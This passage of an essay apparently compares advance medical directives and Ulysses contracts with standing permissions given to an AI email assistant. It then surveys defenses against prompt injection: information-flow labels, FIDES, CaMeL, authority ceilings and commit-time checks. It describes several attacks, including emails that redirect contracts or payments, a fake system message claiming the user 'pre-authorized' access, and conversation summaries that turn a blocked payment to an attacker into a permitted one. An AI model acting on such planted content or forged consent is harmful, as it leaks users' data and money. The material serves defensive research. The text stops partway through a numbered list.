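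Taken at face value, the identity objection implies that a woman's savings stop being hers when her dementia becomes severe, and that her daughter is then visiting a stranger. Few people would accept either conclusion. McMahan's version avoids them, but it doesn't settle whether her earlier or later wishes should take priority.

*Advance Directives: The Principle of Determining Authenticity* proposes that surrogates work out which wishes are authentically the patient's, to avoid having to choose between autonomy and welfare. This would help when a patient's old values still show in what she does. It is less clear what a surrogate should do when a patient's wishes at sixty conflict with her wishes at eighty and each seem authentic to her at that age.

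### Binding yourself before an illness

Much of this difficulty disappears if the person will recover. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he can hear it. Some people with severe mental illness want a similar arrangement. Ulysses contracts let someone agree in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*. She signs the document with a member of her treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. The Netherlands has specific legislation on these directives.

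Bipolar disorder suits such arrangements because severe episodes tend to recur and people usually regain their capacity afterwards. Someone who has had three episodes knows a good deal about what a fourth will be like, so Dresser's worry about poor forecasting is weaker here. After recovering, the patient will also be able to say whether the doctors did the right thing.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people with the condition. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017, and 932 people who said they had a professional diagnosis completed it. Seventy-seven percent thought it was a good idea for someone to state that her care plan should be respected even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode, 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent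 did not think so.

The researchers then analysed the explanations that 565 people gave. In this smaller group 82 percent were in favour, a higher share than among all respondents, mainly because neutral respondents were much less likely to explain their answers. The table shows what share of each group mentioned each reason.

| Reason | In favour (463 people) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
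| Thinking is distorted when unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking is still valid when unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as faster treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm to rights or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or applying the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Supporters mostly described a definite change in their thinking, after which they would refuse help they wanted when well. Some described the illness as turning them into a different person. One respondent, who already let staff detain them when necessary, said the arrangement "gives back the power to me". Only eight people explicitly mentioned reducing the risk of suicide, although that is a large part of the usual medical argument for these directives.

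The opponents gave two kinds of reason. Some said that illness doesn't cancel a person's right to decide. One of them said, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and suspected that a psychiatrist would push to treat it. Other opponents trusted doctors more than written plans and didn't want an earlier guess to get in the way of treating their current symptoms. Several people in all three groups worried that a plan would go out of date if its writer changed her mind and didn't revise it.

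The high level of support should be treated with some caution. The response rate was 5.6 percent, counting carers who filled in a parallel questionnaire, and people already interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. The respondents were mostly white British women, and many had degrees. The question also began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. But many supporters knew what compulsory treatment involves. Thirty-six percent had been detained in hospital at least once, compared with 25 percent of the opponents.

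Somebody also has to recognize when a Ulysses contract should take effect. Researchers have proposed starting compulsory treatment when the risk becomes high enough, or even while the person can still make her own decisions. Most respondents seem to have assumed that the contract would apply only after they had lost that ability, and just 12 worried about doctors stepping in too soon.

### What Dutch and Quebec law allow

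Two legal systems have had to decide how far a written request can authorize an irreversible act once its writer has lost capacity. In the Dutch case, a woman had written that she wanted to die if she had severe dementia and could no longer avoid moving into an institution. She was 74 when a doctor carried out euthanasia in 2016, and a district court later acquitted the doctor (Associated Press, 2020). The Procurator General appealed to clarify the law, because the Supreme Court had never interpreted the euthanasia statute in the 18 years since it took effect (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*).

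The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal and ruled that a doctor may act on such a request, subject to several conditions:

- The request must specifically ask for euthanasia in advanced dementia, when the patient can no longer express her will.
- The doctor must interpret it in light of other evidence about what the patient intended, as well as its wording.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, which advanced dementia can sometimes cause without any other illness.
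- There is reason for the doctor to consult two independent colleagues instead of the usual one.

Even if the patient has developed the condition she described, her later behaviour may rule out euthanasia. If she wrote that she wanted to die once dementia had made her miserable, but she now spends her days cheerfully in the garden, the doctor may have to conclude that this isn't the situation she meant. Such behaviour doesn't count as a competent change of mind, but it can be evidence about whether the request applies.

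The ruling therefore supports Dworkin's view less than it first seems to. A clear request isn't enough without unbearable suffering, so the contented patient at the centre of the philosophical argument would usually not qualify. The Mental Capacity Act could protect her less. If she had validly refused life-sustaining treatment for her present condition, and nothing in section 25 ended that refusal, her doctors would have to let her die even without a finding that she was suffering.

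The court said that patients with advanced dementia may behave irrationally or unpredictably during euthanasia, and that this can be a reason to give them medication beforehand. This part of the ruling is awkward because resistance might be a symptom or a sign that the request doesn't fit the patient's situation, and a sedated patient can't show further resistance. The doctor needs to determine which it is before she gives the drug.

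These cases are very rare. DutchNews.nl (2020) reports that about 2.4 percent of the 6,126 euthanasia notifications in the Netherlands in 2018, or roughly 147, involved people with dementia, only two of whom had severe dementia.

Since October 2024, Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical aid in dying from people with a serious and incurable illness that will take away their capacity to consent. Lethbridge News Now describes a woman with a failing short-term memory whose request sets out the conditions for ending her life, including whether she can still remember her children. That condition is more precise than "severe dementia", but someone will still have to decide whether she remembers her children if she recognizes their faces but can't recall their names.

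The register held 1,110 advance requests on 3 July 2025, according to the Ministère de la Santé et des Services sociaux (2025). By 31 October, a year after the scheme began, the total was 1,752, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Nombre de directives médicales anticipées (DMA)* (2025). These are requests received, and many of the people who made them may not lose capacity for years.

For most of this time, Canada's Criminal Code has prohibited what Quebec allows. Provincial prosecutors issued directions to reassure doctors, but AQDMD's *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026) says some clinicians remained reluctant because they feared prosecution. AQDMD campaigns for access to assisted dying, so it has an interest in stressing this obstacle. On 7 October 2026, the federal justice minister, Sean Fraser, announced a bill to decriminalize advance requests.

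Neither system gives the patient a right to have her request carried out. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018* explains that the Dutch statute allows a doctor to treat the written declaration as a request. A reluctant doctor can decline. Under English law, however, a doctor must follow a valid advance refusal.

### Why a refusal binds and a request doesn't

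The leading English case on this difference is *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005). Burke had a progressive illness and feared that doctors would one day withdraw his artificial nutrition and hydration while he was still competent and wanted to live. The first judge, Munby, who had also decided the HE case, ruled that a patient's decision to have this treatment, whether made while competent or in a valid advance directive, generally settled that it was in his best interests. The Court of Appeal set the ruling aside.

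The appeal judges accepted that a patient has a paramount right to refuse treatment, but held that he can't insist on a particular treatment, because his demand doesn't in itself create a duty for a doctor to provide it. Burke had nothing to fear, since a hospital that admits a patient must take reasonable steps to keep him alive, and his wish to live would reinforce that duty. A doctor who deliberately ended his life by stopping the treatment against his wishes would have no defence to a charge of murder.

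For ordinary treatment, the court adopted the General Medical Council's account. The doctor decides which treatments would benefit the patient overall and explains them. The patient can accept one or refuse them all, even for irrational reasons or no reason. If he asks for a treatment that the doctor thinks won't help, she doesn't have to provide it but should offer to arrange a second opinion.

The same difference applies to decisions made in advance. The court read the Mental Capacity Act as requiring doctors to obey a valid advance refusal, but only to consider an advance request when judging the patient's best interests. If a patient asks in advance for life support in a permanent vegetative state, the request alone doesn't oblige doctors to provide it.

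Suppose that in January Ana told her assistant never to send files outside the company, and on Monday she told it that it may always send email. Her January instruction resembles a refusal. Monday's is more like consent to an operation than a request, because it allows the assistant to send email without obliging it to, just as consent allows a surgeon to operate without obliging him to. If the assistant holds an email it was allowed to send, it may annoy Ana or cost her money, but it hasn't done anything she forbade.

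Part of the reasoning in Burke applies to Ana's assistant. It can obey a ban by doing nothing, which takes very little judgement, but to act on a broad permission it has to work out whether she would want each new email. The evidence on stability supports the same distinction, since patients' refusals of treatment tended to be more stable than their requests for it.

The part about professional judgement doesn't apply to the assistant. A doctor may decline to give a treatment because she is trained to know that it won't help. The assistant has no similar standing to withhold the meeting notes because it thinks the meetings are a waste of time. It may stop only because it is unsure what Ana permitted or doubts its own reliability.

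An instruction can also be worded as a ban but require action. The assistant can obey "Never leave a supplier unpaid" only by making payments, which an attacker could exploit with a false invoice. The special protection for bans makes sense only for those that the assistant can satisfy by not acting.

With that restriction, "never send files outside the company" should outlast "always allow". If a change in circumstances ended both instructions, little would go wrong, because the assistant couldn't send anything without permission. The danger is that the ban ends while the permission continues. The one-way rule for lapses prevents this by letting only Ana lift a ban.

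### Ana isn't the patient

The medical comparison fails because Ana can still make a competent decision. In Dworkin's argument, a patient's earlier decision binds her only because she can no longer make a competent new one. On Thursday, Ana is like the competent Jehovah's Witness, whose change of mind the doctors should accept at once. She is also the same person she was in January, and no one doubts that she can value things. So precedent autonomy gives no reason to hold her to a limit she now wants to remove.

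But an assistant misled by the supplier's message may be more like someone entering a manic episode. A limit she set in January predates the message, which is a good reason to trust it over the assistant's view on Thursday, even if the assistant was better than she was at most of the work.

Ana's limit is therefore a Ulysses contract that restrains a system acting for her instead of restraining Ana herself. The most serious objection in the bipolar survey is that Ulysses contracts override a person's will while she is still entitled to exercise it. That objection doesn't apply when software blocks the assistant from sending a contract, provided that Ana can still lift the limit herself.

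### How she can change her mind

Ana may really have changed her mind. Perhaps she set the January limit during a dispute with a former client, the dispute is over, and she now sends files to outside lawyers every week. People in the bipolar survey similarly worried that an old plan might not match what its writer now wanted. If Ana has given up the limit, an assistant that kept enforcing it would help no one.

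Ana can deal with this by lifting the limit, but the software needs a way to verify that the instruction came from her. A supplier's email saying that she has approved outside transfers shouldn't count, nor should a web page or a note in the assistant's memory, because a stranger could have written or influenced any of them. A control in her account settings is much better evidence, provided that nobody else, including the assistant, can change it.

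An ordinary chat message is less straightforward. If Ana types "go ahead and send it to the lawyer", the software that receives the message can record that it came from her, but the model may confuse her words with words in the supplier's email. The software should therefore take the change directly from Ana instead of relying on the assistant to report that she has lifted the limit, because the limit was there to guard against the assistant's errors of judgement.

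The fixed prohibitions in ConLeash already work partly like this. If Ana clicked "allow" on a prompt for some other purpose, that wouldn't cancel her January limit. She would have to change the prohibition itself.

Munby's ruling in the HE case that nobody can insist on a written revocation of an advance refusal protects patients who may have changed their minds and then become too ill to fill in a form. It doesn't rule out such a formal requirement for Ana, who can open her settings in a minute. Adding a limit should be easier still. If she casually tells the assistant to stop sending files to a client, the software should apply the new limit straight away, because a mistaken restriction is usually easy to reverse.

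An old limit is also easier to notice here than in a hospital. A patient's refusal may stay in a file for twenty years before anyone relies on it. Ana would notice her limit the first time it blocked an email, and the software could show her when and why she set it so she could decide whether it still made sense.

A secure control can't protect Ana if the attacker deceives her instead of the assistant. A convincing caller might persuade her to open her settings and remove the limit herself. She could prepare for this with a real Ulysses contract, for example by choosing in January to delay any removal by a day. The delay would give her time to discover the fraud, but it would also hold her to her January choice when she was competent and had changed her mind without being deceived. Dworkin would let the competent Jehovah's Witness have a transfusion immediately. Waiting a day for a file is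 a much smaller imposition than being refused a transfusion, but the delay still needs a better justification than a limit that binds only the assistant.

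## Detecting that an agent has read untrusted content

A control that only Ana can change protects the limits she sets, but it doesn't help with Monday's permission to send email. That permission should narrow once the assistant has read something a stranger may have written, so the system has to track what the assistant reads. The ordinary software that runs the assistant's tools can do this because it fetches every message and can identify where each came from. The assistant's own account is less reliable, since the supplier's message may have affected its reasoning.

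Information-flow control uses this knowledge. Computer scientists developed the method for conventional programs in the 1970s. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes how researchers have adapted it to agents, and stresses that an agent can behave unsafely because of what influenced it, not only because of what the content looks like.

### How labels spread

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps. The software labels each piece of data that the agent takes in, passes the labels on to whatever the agent produces from that data, and checks them before each tool call. The simplest labels are trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$). When the agent combines several items, the result takes the least trusted label among them:

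$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n, \qquad T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

Here $\ell$ is a label and $\sqcup$ means "combined with". The software allows a consequential act, such as sending an email, only if the labels of everything that influenced the act combine to $T$. It is hard to tell which parts of its input a language model used, so the basic version assumes it used everything in its working memory.

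Suppose Ana typed the meeting notes herself. Her Thursday then goes like this:

| What the assistant does | Label of the new item | Label of its memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives Ana's request | Trusted | Trusted | |
| Opens the meeting notes | Trusted | Trusted | |
| Reads the supplier's message | Untrusted | Untrusted | |
| Proposes to send the notes to the team | | Untrusted | Held |
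| Proposes to send the contract to the new address | | Untrusted | Held |
| Proposes to send the invoice reply to the new address | | Untrusted | Held |

The call to send the notes fails only because the assistant opened the supplier's message first. Reading something reliable afterwards doesn't help, because $T \sqcup U = U$. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that no amount of further reading can unblock a call that fails for this reason.

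A separate set of labels can record who may see each item. In Microsoft's example, Alex's assistant has read an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex may see anything the assistant writes from both emails, so the software won't let the assistant send it to Marco. Labels like these could stop Ana's contract from going to a stranger even if the software had wrongly trusted the address.

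### Why one label for the whole memory fails

An email assistant reads strangers' messages all day, so under the basic rule Ana's permission would lapse with the first one each morning. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental version of these labels for developers, says that one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that item. Trail of Bits recommends a similarly strict rule for browser agents, under which an agent that has loaded content from one site could send requests only to that site, and an agent that has loaded content from several sites could send none.

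Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how such control affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8 percent of the banking tasks and 93.3 percent of the Slack tasks. With a single label for the agent's memory and a check before each tool call, those rates fell to 37.5 and 20.0 percent. Completion of travel tasks didn't fall, because the rules let many travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted data.

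One remedy is to divide the work among several agents, each with its own memory and label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. Their labels marked sensitive data, but these spread in the same way as labels for untrusted content. Using more agents reduced the spread but created many more connections to monitor. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. Even the best arrangement couldn't prevent the loss, so the researchers conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove labels.

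*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls one such exception "endorsement", which means treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. It also notes that designers have to choose how finely to label data. For example, they could label each message in the agent's memory, or label each passage by its source website.

### FIDES: hiding what strangers wrote

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels individual values and tries to keep untrusted ones away from the planner, the model that decides which tool to use next. It works as follows:

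1. A tool returns a result, such as a list of emails, with a label on each field.
2. If a field is less trusted than the planner's memory, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. The planner's memory stays trusted.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what is in it. FIDES fills in the contents, with their label, when it makes the call.
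4. If the planner needs to know something about the contents, it can put a question to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into another untrusted variable.
5. The planner can also open a variable and read it, but its memory then becomes untrusted.
6. Before each consequential call, FIDES checks the label on the decision to make the call and, where the rules require it, the labels on the details.

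On Thursday, the supplier's message would be stored in a variable and the planner's memory would stay trusted, so the notes could go to the team. If the rules required a trusted recipient, FIDES would hold back both the contract and the invoice reply, because the address for both came from the variable.

The rules can be looser about the body of an email than about its recipient, because an agent that summarizes the news for a colleague has to be able to send untrusted text. But untrusted text can still manipulate the quarantined model's output. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model produce an empty summary. If the assistant used the supplier's message to write Ana's notes and the rules allowed an untrusted body, a false account number could get into the notes in the same way.

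FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to a yes or no. If the question is whether an email asks for a meeting, an attacker can cause a wrong answer but can't pass an instruction to the planner, so a designer may decide to let the planner see the answer and carry on. This is reasonable for meetings but would be a mistake for a question such as "Has Ana approved this payment?", because an attacker needs only a false yes to get the payment made.

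In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. Hiding untrusted values cut this to 21 even without checks on tool calls, and with the checks no attack succeeded. The checks also stopped every attack on the single-label agent, so hiding mainly helps the agent complete more tasks. FIDES completed about 50 percent of tasks, averaged across the four kinds, compared with 42 percent for the single-label agent and 84 percent for the unprotected one. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the single-label agent grew from 8 points to 16.

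Many of the failures were deliberate. Some banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

Hiding data can also lead to poor decisions. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so the planner treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The change broke no rule, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

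### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) also uses two models, but it fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls and how data passes between them. An interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from a document or message, a quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores it as a value that the privileged model never sees.

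Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. The program reads the channel, has the quarantined model find the address, and sends the message. Someone who writes in the channel can't add a step to the program, but they can supply a false address. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a rule and allows or blocks the call.

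CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in how the agent handles unexpected tool results. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return, whereas an agent using FIDES can choose to look at untrusted data and accept the restrictions that follow.

If Ana asks for today's notes to go to the team, CaMeL can write the whole program before it reads any mail, so the supplier's message can't affect the program. If she asks it to send the contract to the address in that message, the steps are clear but the address is untrusted, so a rule can stop the call. But people often give standing permission to avoid specifying each act, and a request like "Deal with my email" is hard to turn into a program before anyone has read the email.

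*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77 percent of the tasks evaluated. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 50 percent for FIDES, because the result depends heavily on the underlying model and the rules. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30 percent on AgentDojo.

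CaMeL applies its rules to one tool call at a time, while the agent is running. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. Ana's company could require an approval step before any contract goes out. If some route through the program skips the approval, the checker returns that route and the privileged model can repair the plan. The checker includes routes through loops that may never occur, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

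### Newer results

Kolluri and colleagues think it is unfair to compare these systems with an unprotected agent, because real agents usually ask a person before doing anything consequential. They instead counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without asking anyone, and by this measure labels save the user work. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential act finished 24.3 percent of the tasks, an agent with a single label finished 35.5 percent, FIDES finished 50.1 percent, and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1 percent.

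Prudentia describes the labels and rules to the planner so that the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole message. If an email lists ten jobs, Ana can endorse the email once instead of approving each job. But if she endorsed the supplier's message and it contained a hidden instruction, the instruction would become trusted too. The researchers' security results assume that people would notice and stop any action an attack caused.

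APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, has a temporary copy of the agent read the untrusted message. The copy's memory becomes untrusted, but it can return only one of a fixed set of answers, and the original agent's label doesn't change. In the team's own tests, the agent completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. A misled copy can still return a false answer, so somebody has to decide whether to trust it.

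Another approach is to work out which messages influenced the model. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds a smaller set of messages, regenerates the answer from those alone, and gives the answer only their labels. If the supplier's message had not affected Ana's notes, the notes could stay trusted. But an attacker benefits whenever the method leaves out a message that did influence the model.

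### Classifiers and persuasive messages

A classifier is a program, often a language model, that estimates whether a message is an attack based on its text, regardless of where it came from. This helps Ana because an honest supplier's message would pass without interrupting her. An information-flow system, by contrast, treats honest and dishonest suppliers the same way, since both are outsiders.

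An effective attack may be hard to recognize. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the use of plausible lies to manipulate people. Early attacks were often plain orders to any AI that visited a web page. In a more elaborate attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, an email about a company restructuring listed routine-looking tasks that included sending an employee's details to a supposed compliance system. It worked half the time in a test where the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's email.

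To catch that email, a classifier would need to know that the compliance system was false. OpenAI compares this task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says that filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this sort. It also says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail anyway, because the model refuses to comply.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attacks defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time and got past 12 other probabilistic defences about as easily. Both classifiers and attacks may have improved since then.

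There is a mathematical limit as well. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, consider any system that sees only text and decides whether to act on a detail in it, such as an account number. Let $p_L$ be the chance that it accepts a legitimate record and $p_A$ the chance that it accepts an attacker's. They prove that

$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

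The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the distributions of what the system might read in the two cases. It runs from 0, when the two are impossible to tell apart, to 1, when they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1, a system that accepts 95 percent of genuine notices must accept at least 85 percent of forged ones. If the attacker copies the genuine format perfectly and nothing else reveals the forgery, the system accepts both equally often. Instructions hidden in a document are easier to catch, because there is no reason for a genuine invoice to contain any.

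When Ana leaves details to a document, this limit remains even with a label, because the honest change of address and the false one get the same label. The label only ensures that the software detects both. To tell them apart, someone has to add information from outside the text, such as confirmation from a supplier whose identity the software can verify.

Labels can also miss untrusted content. Microsoft's experimental release treats data from a tool as trusted if the developer forgot to label the tool. GitHub's software for connecting agents labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted and those from public ones as untrusted. This is a sensible starting point, but if a colleague pastes a stranger's text into a private file, that text is labeled as trusted. Similarly, if Ana's assistant trusted every email from her team, it would trust a message from the supplier that a teammate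 forwarded.

Costa and colleagues mention that the two methods could be combined by having a classifier upgrade the trust level of messages that look safe, but they warn that relying on probabilistic detectors could weaken the guarantees. A persuasive malicious message that the classifier missed would benefit most from such an upgrade.

### Content that claims the user has agreed

Some attackers write that the user has already given permission. The restructuring email said the assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee records. Microsoft describes a public bug report whose last paragraph, made to look like a system message, tells the agent that the user has "pre-authorized" access to confidential files. A model that misidentifies the source of such a claim could treat it as the user's own decision.

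A stranger's word isn't Ana's consent, and it is weak evidence that she gave any. Let $A$ mean that she agreed and $C$ that the message contains a claim that she did. Bayes' rule gives the odds that she agreed once the assistant has seen the claim:

$$\frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(\neg A \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(C \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

A claim that Ana has agreed is evidence that she has only if people are more likely to write it when she has agreed than when she hasn't. An attacker can easily write it whether or not she has. An honest supplier seldom needs to tell Ana's assistant what she has permitted, so the claim may even be evidence that she hasn't agreed.

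Sometimes the claim will be true, as when the supplier writes "as Ana agreed on the phone" and she did agree. Even then, the agent has reason to ask her but not to act on the claim.

Under information-flow control, the claim gets the same label as the rest of the message. In Microsoft's example, the agent may believe the bug report and open the confidential file, which the rules allow. But the file's contents carry a private label, so the software blocks the agent from posting them in a public comment, even if no one recognizes that the claim was false.

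### What the assistant remembers

A claim of permission can also arise by accident in the agent's own notes. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the software has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 of these summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the software put every one where it puts the user's messages.

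Progent is a system that works out from the user's request what an agent may do. It was tested with new rules drawn up for each request. In one case, the user asked about her spending in March, and a transaction record contained an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocked the payment because a question about spending doesn't permit one. A summary then listed the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treated the summary as the user's request and permitted one transfer, to the attacker's account.

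In another test, the user had named the account for her rent, and a notice gave a different one as plain information. When the rules were based on the summary, Progent would have allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91 percent of cases with one model writing the rules and 59 percent with another. It would never have allowed that payment when the rules were based on the user's own words.

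The proposed solution still gives the agent the summary, but gives the permission system the user's original messages. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker's action succeeded. In Ana's case, the permission system would read her January limit and Monday's permission in her own words, not in the assistant's summary.

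Information that an agent saves can cause trouble much later. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker has put his own account number on the invoice, Tuesday's request is genuine and the agent's steps are correct, but the money goes to the attacker.

The system saves each result with its label and shows the planner only a description, such as "invoice details". When a later step needs the contents, the software retrieves them, and the original label still applies. Attacks succeeded 0.0 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2 percent on a version with linked requests. Turning on the label checks also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on the linked version, mainly because many legitimate tasks depend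 on outside information.

Ana's assistant might save the supplier's new address on Thursday and use it a month later, when she asks it to send a renewal. If it saved only the address, the entry would look like something Ana had told it. Saving the label too would show that the address came from a stranger's message and that nobody had confirmed it. The assistant also needs to save each fact separately. If it combined a month of correspondence into one page of notes, a single untrusted message would make the whole page untrusted, including what Ana had written herself.

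## Reducing an agent's authority while the task goes on

Once the software detects that Ana's assistant has read a supplier's message, it has to set how much of Monday's permission stays in force. Cancelling all of it would delay the meeting notes every time a stranger wrote to her, but leaving it unchanged could let the contract go out. Several researchers and companies have designed systems that instead narrow the permission until someone has checked the new facts.

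### A ceiling and a list of changes

Agents change while they hold a permission. They save memories, gain tools and hand work to other agents. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe a coding agent that stores untrusted text as a rule for its future work and still has the access its user gave it beforehand. In their model, a permission fixes three things when the user gives it:

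- a ceiling, $B$, which is the set of all acts the agent could ever perform under the permission;
- a starting authority, $P_0$, which is the part of $B$ that is active at first;
- a "transition envelope", which lists the kinds of change that the permission may survive.

While the agent works, the software proposes how much authority should be active, and a monitor outside the agent trims the proposal to fit under the ceiling:

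$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

Here $P_t$ is the active authority at time $t$, and $\cap$ keeps only the acts that are in both sets. The software can reduce the active authority at any time without giving a reason. To increase it, or to swap one power for another, the software needs a kind of evidence specified in the permission. No evidence can raise $B$ itself, so if the agent needs more authority than $B$ allows, the user has to give a new permission.

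The list of changes works separately from the ceiling. The monitor labels each relevant change and, before the next consequential act, checks that every label since the permission began is on the list. If one isn't, the monitor suspends the whole permission, even if the next act is well below the ceiling. For example, even an agent that may only read one folder would have to stop after a switch to an unlisted model.

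Zhang and Zhang suggest watching the agent's instructions and memory, its tools, its helpers, the stage of the task, the outside content that influences it, and the safeguards around it. The stage of the task is easy to overlook because the agent itself may not change. An assistant that moves from drafting an email to sending it keeps the same model, memory and tools, but its mistakes now reach other people.

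### The three emails under the model

Suppose Monday's "always" meant that the most Ana's agent could be allowed to do was send any email. What happens on Thursday then depends on how the designer chose to treat the agent's authority after it reads an outsider's message.

| Proposed email | Reading isn't on the list | Reading is on the list, and full authority stays active | Reading is on the list, but authority shrinks to the notes |
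|---|---|---|---|
| Notes to the team | Held | Sent | Sent |
| Contract to the new address | Held | Sent | Held |
| Invoice reply to the new address | Held | Sent | Held until someone confirms the address |

The last column shows the middle course. The contract and the invoice reply are still under the ceiling, so releasing them wouldn't require new permission from Ana, but the monitor would need evidence. For the reply, a call to the supplier on a number Ana already had might be enough. That call wouldn't be enough for the contract, because it would show that the address is real but not that Ana wants a signed contract sent there.

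A lower ceiling would be safer. If the software had built Ana's January limit on outside files into $B$, no evidence would be enough to release the contract. Ana would have to lift the limit herself.

The model doesn't require a suspension every time an agent reads something. Zhang and Zhang separate text that informs a single answer from text that the agent saves or builds into a plan, since saved text can shape many later acts. That seems too lenient for an email assistant, because the supplier's message could redirect the next email even if the assistant never saved it.

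### What the theorem leaves out

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can take its acts beyond a ceiling that the user set. The main step is a chain of inclusions:

$$\text{Eff}(a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

$\text{Eff}(a)$ is what the act $a$ actually does, and $\text{Req}(a)$ is what the monitor has established was requested. The proof assumes that every consequential act passes through the monitor, that no act does more than the monitor has established, that helpers also stay under a ceiling, and that the agent can't alter the monitor. The second assumption may be the hardest to guarantee. For example, a "send" tool that also uploaded each attachment to a public website would violate it.

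Even when all the assumptions hold, the protection depends on how strict the ceiling is. If the ceiling is "any email", an assistant that sends Ana's contract to a fraudster is still within it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that she would still trust the agent, or that the act serves her purpose. It also doesn't rule out leaks that combine two permitted acts. An assistant that may read her files and write to suppliers could read a file and then send its contents to a supplier.

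Some companies want agents to earn more freedom through good performance. Under the model, if an agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to produce it too, and the only firm limit is then the ceiling on the agent's authority. A firm limit below that ceiling has to depend on something the agent can't bring about, such as a person's signature or an outside audit. Forty sets of notes sent without complaint suggest that Ana's assistant is reliable at sending notes, but they are poor evidence that it will resist the next hostile email.

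Earned authority also tends to accumulate, because the evidence for it doesn't go away. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any power the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. That reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes, but an attacker could earn the power back the same way as before.

Zhang and Zhang ran no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often a list of this kind would suspend useful work for harmless reasons.

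### Checking at the moment of the act

An agent often gets approval, prepares a request and carries it out later. If Ana withdraws her permission at 10:00, an email that the agent queued at 9:55 may still go out at 10:05. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes "commit-time authorization", which checks the permission at the last point where the system can still withhold the act. The check and the act form one indivisible operation, so nothing can change between them.

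At that point the system looks for one complete justification, which has up to five parts:

1. A live approval names this exact act.
2. The facts that the approval relied on are still true.
3. Any earlier steps that it depended on are finished.
4. The request matches the approved act, including its target and contents.
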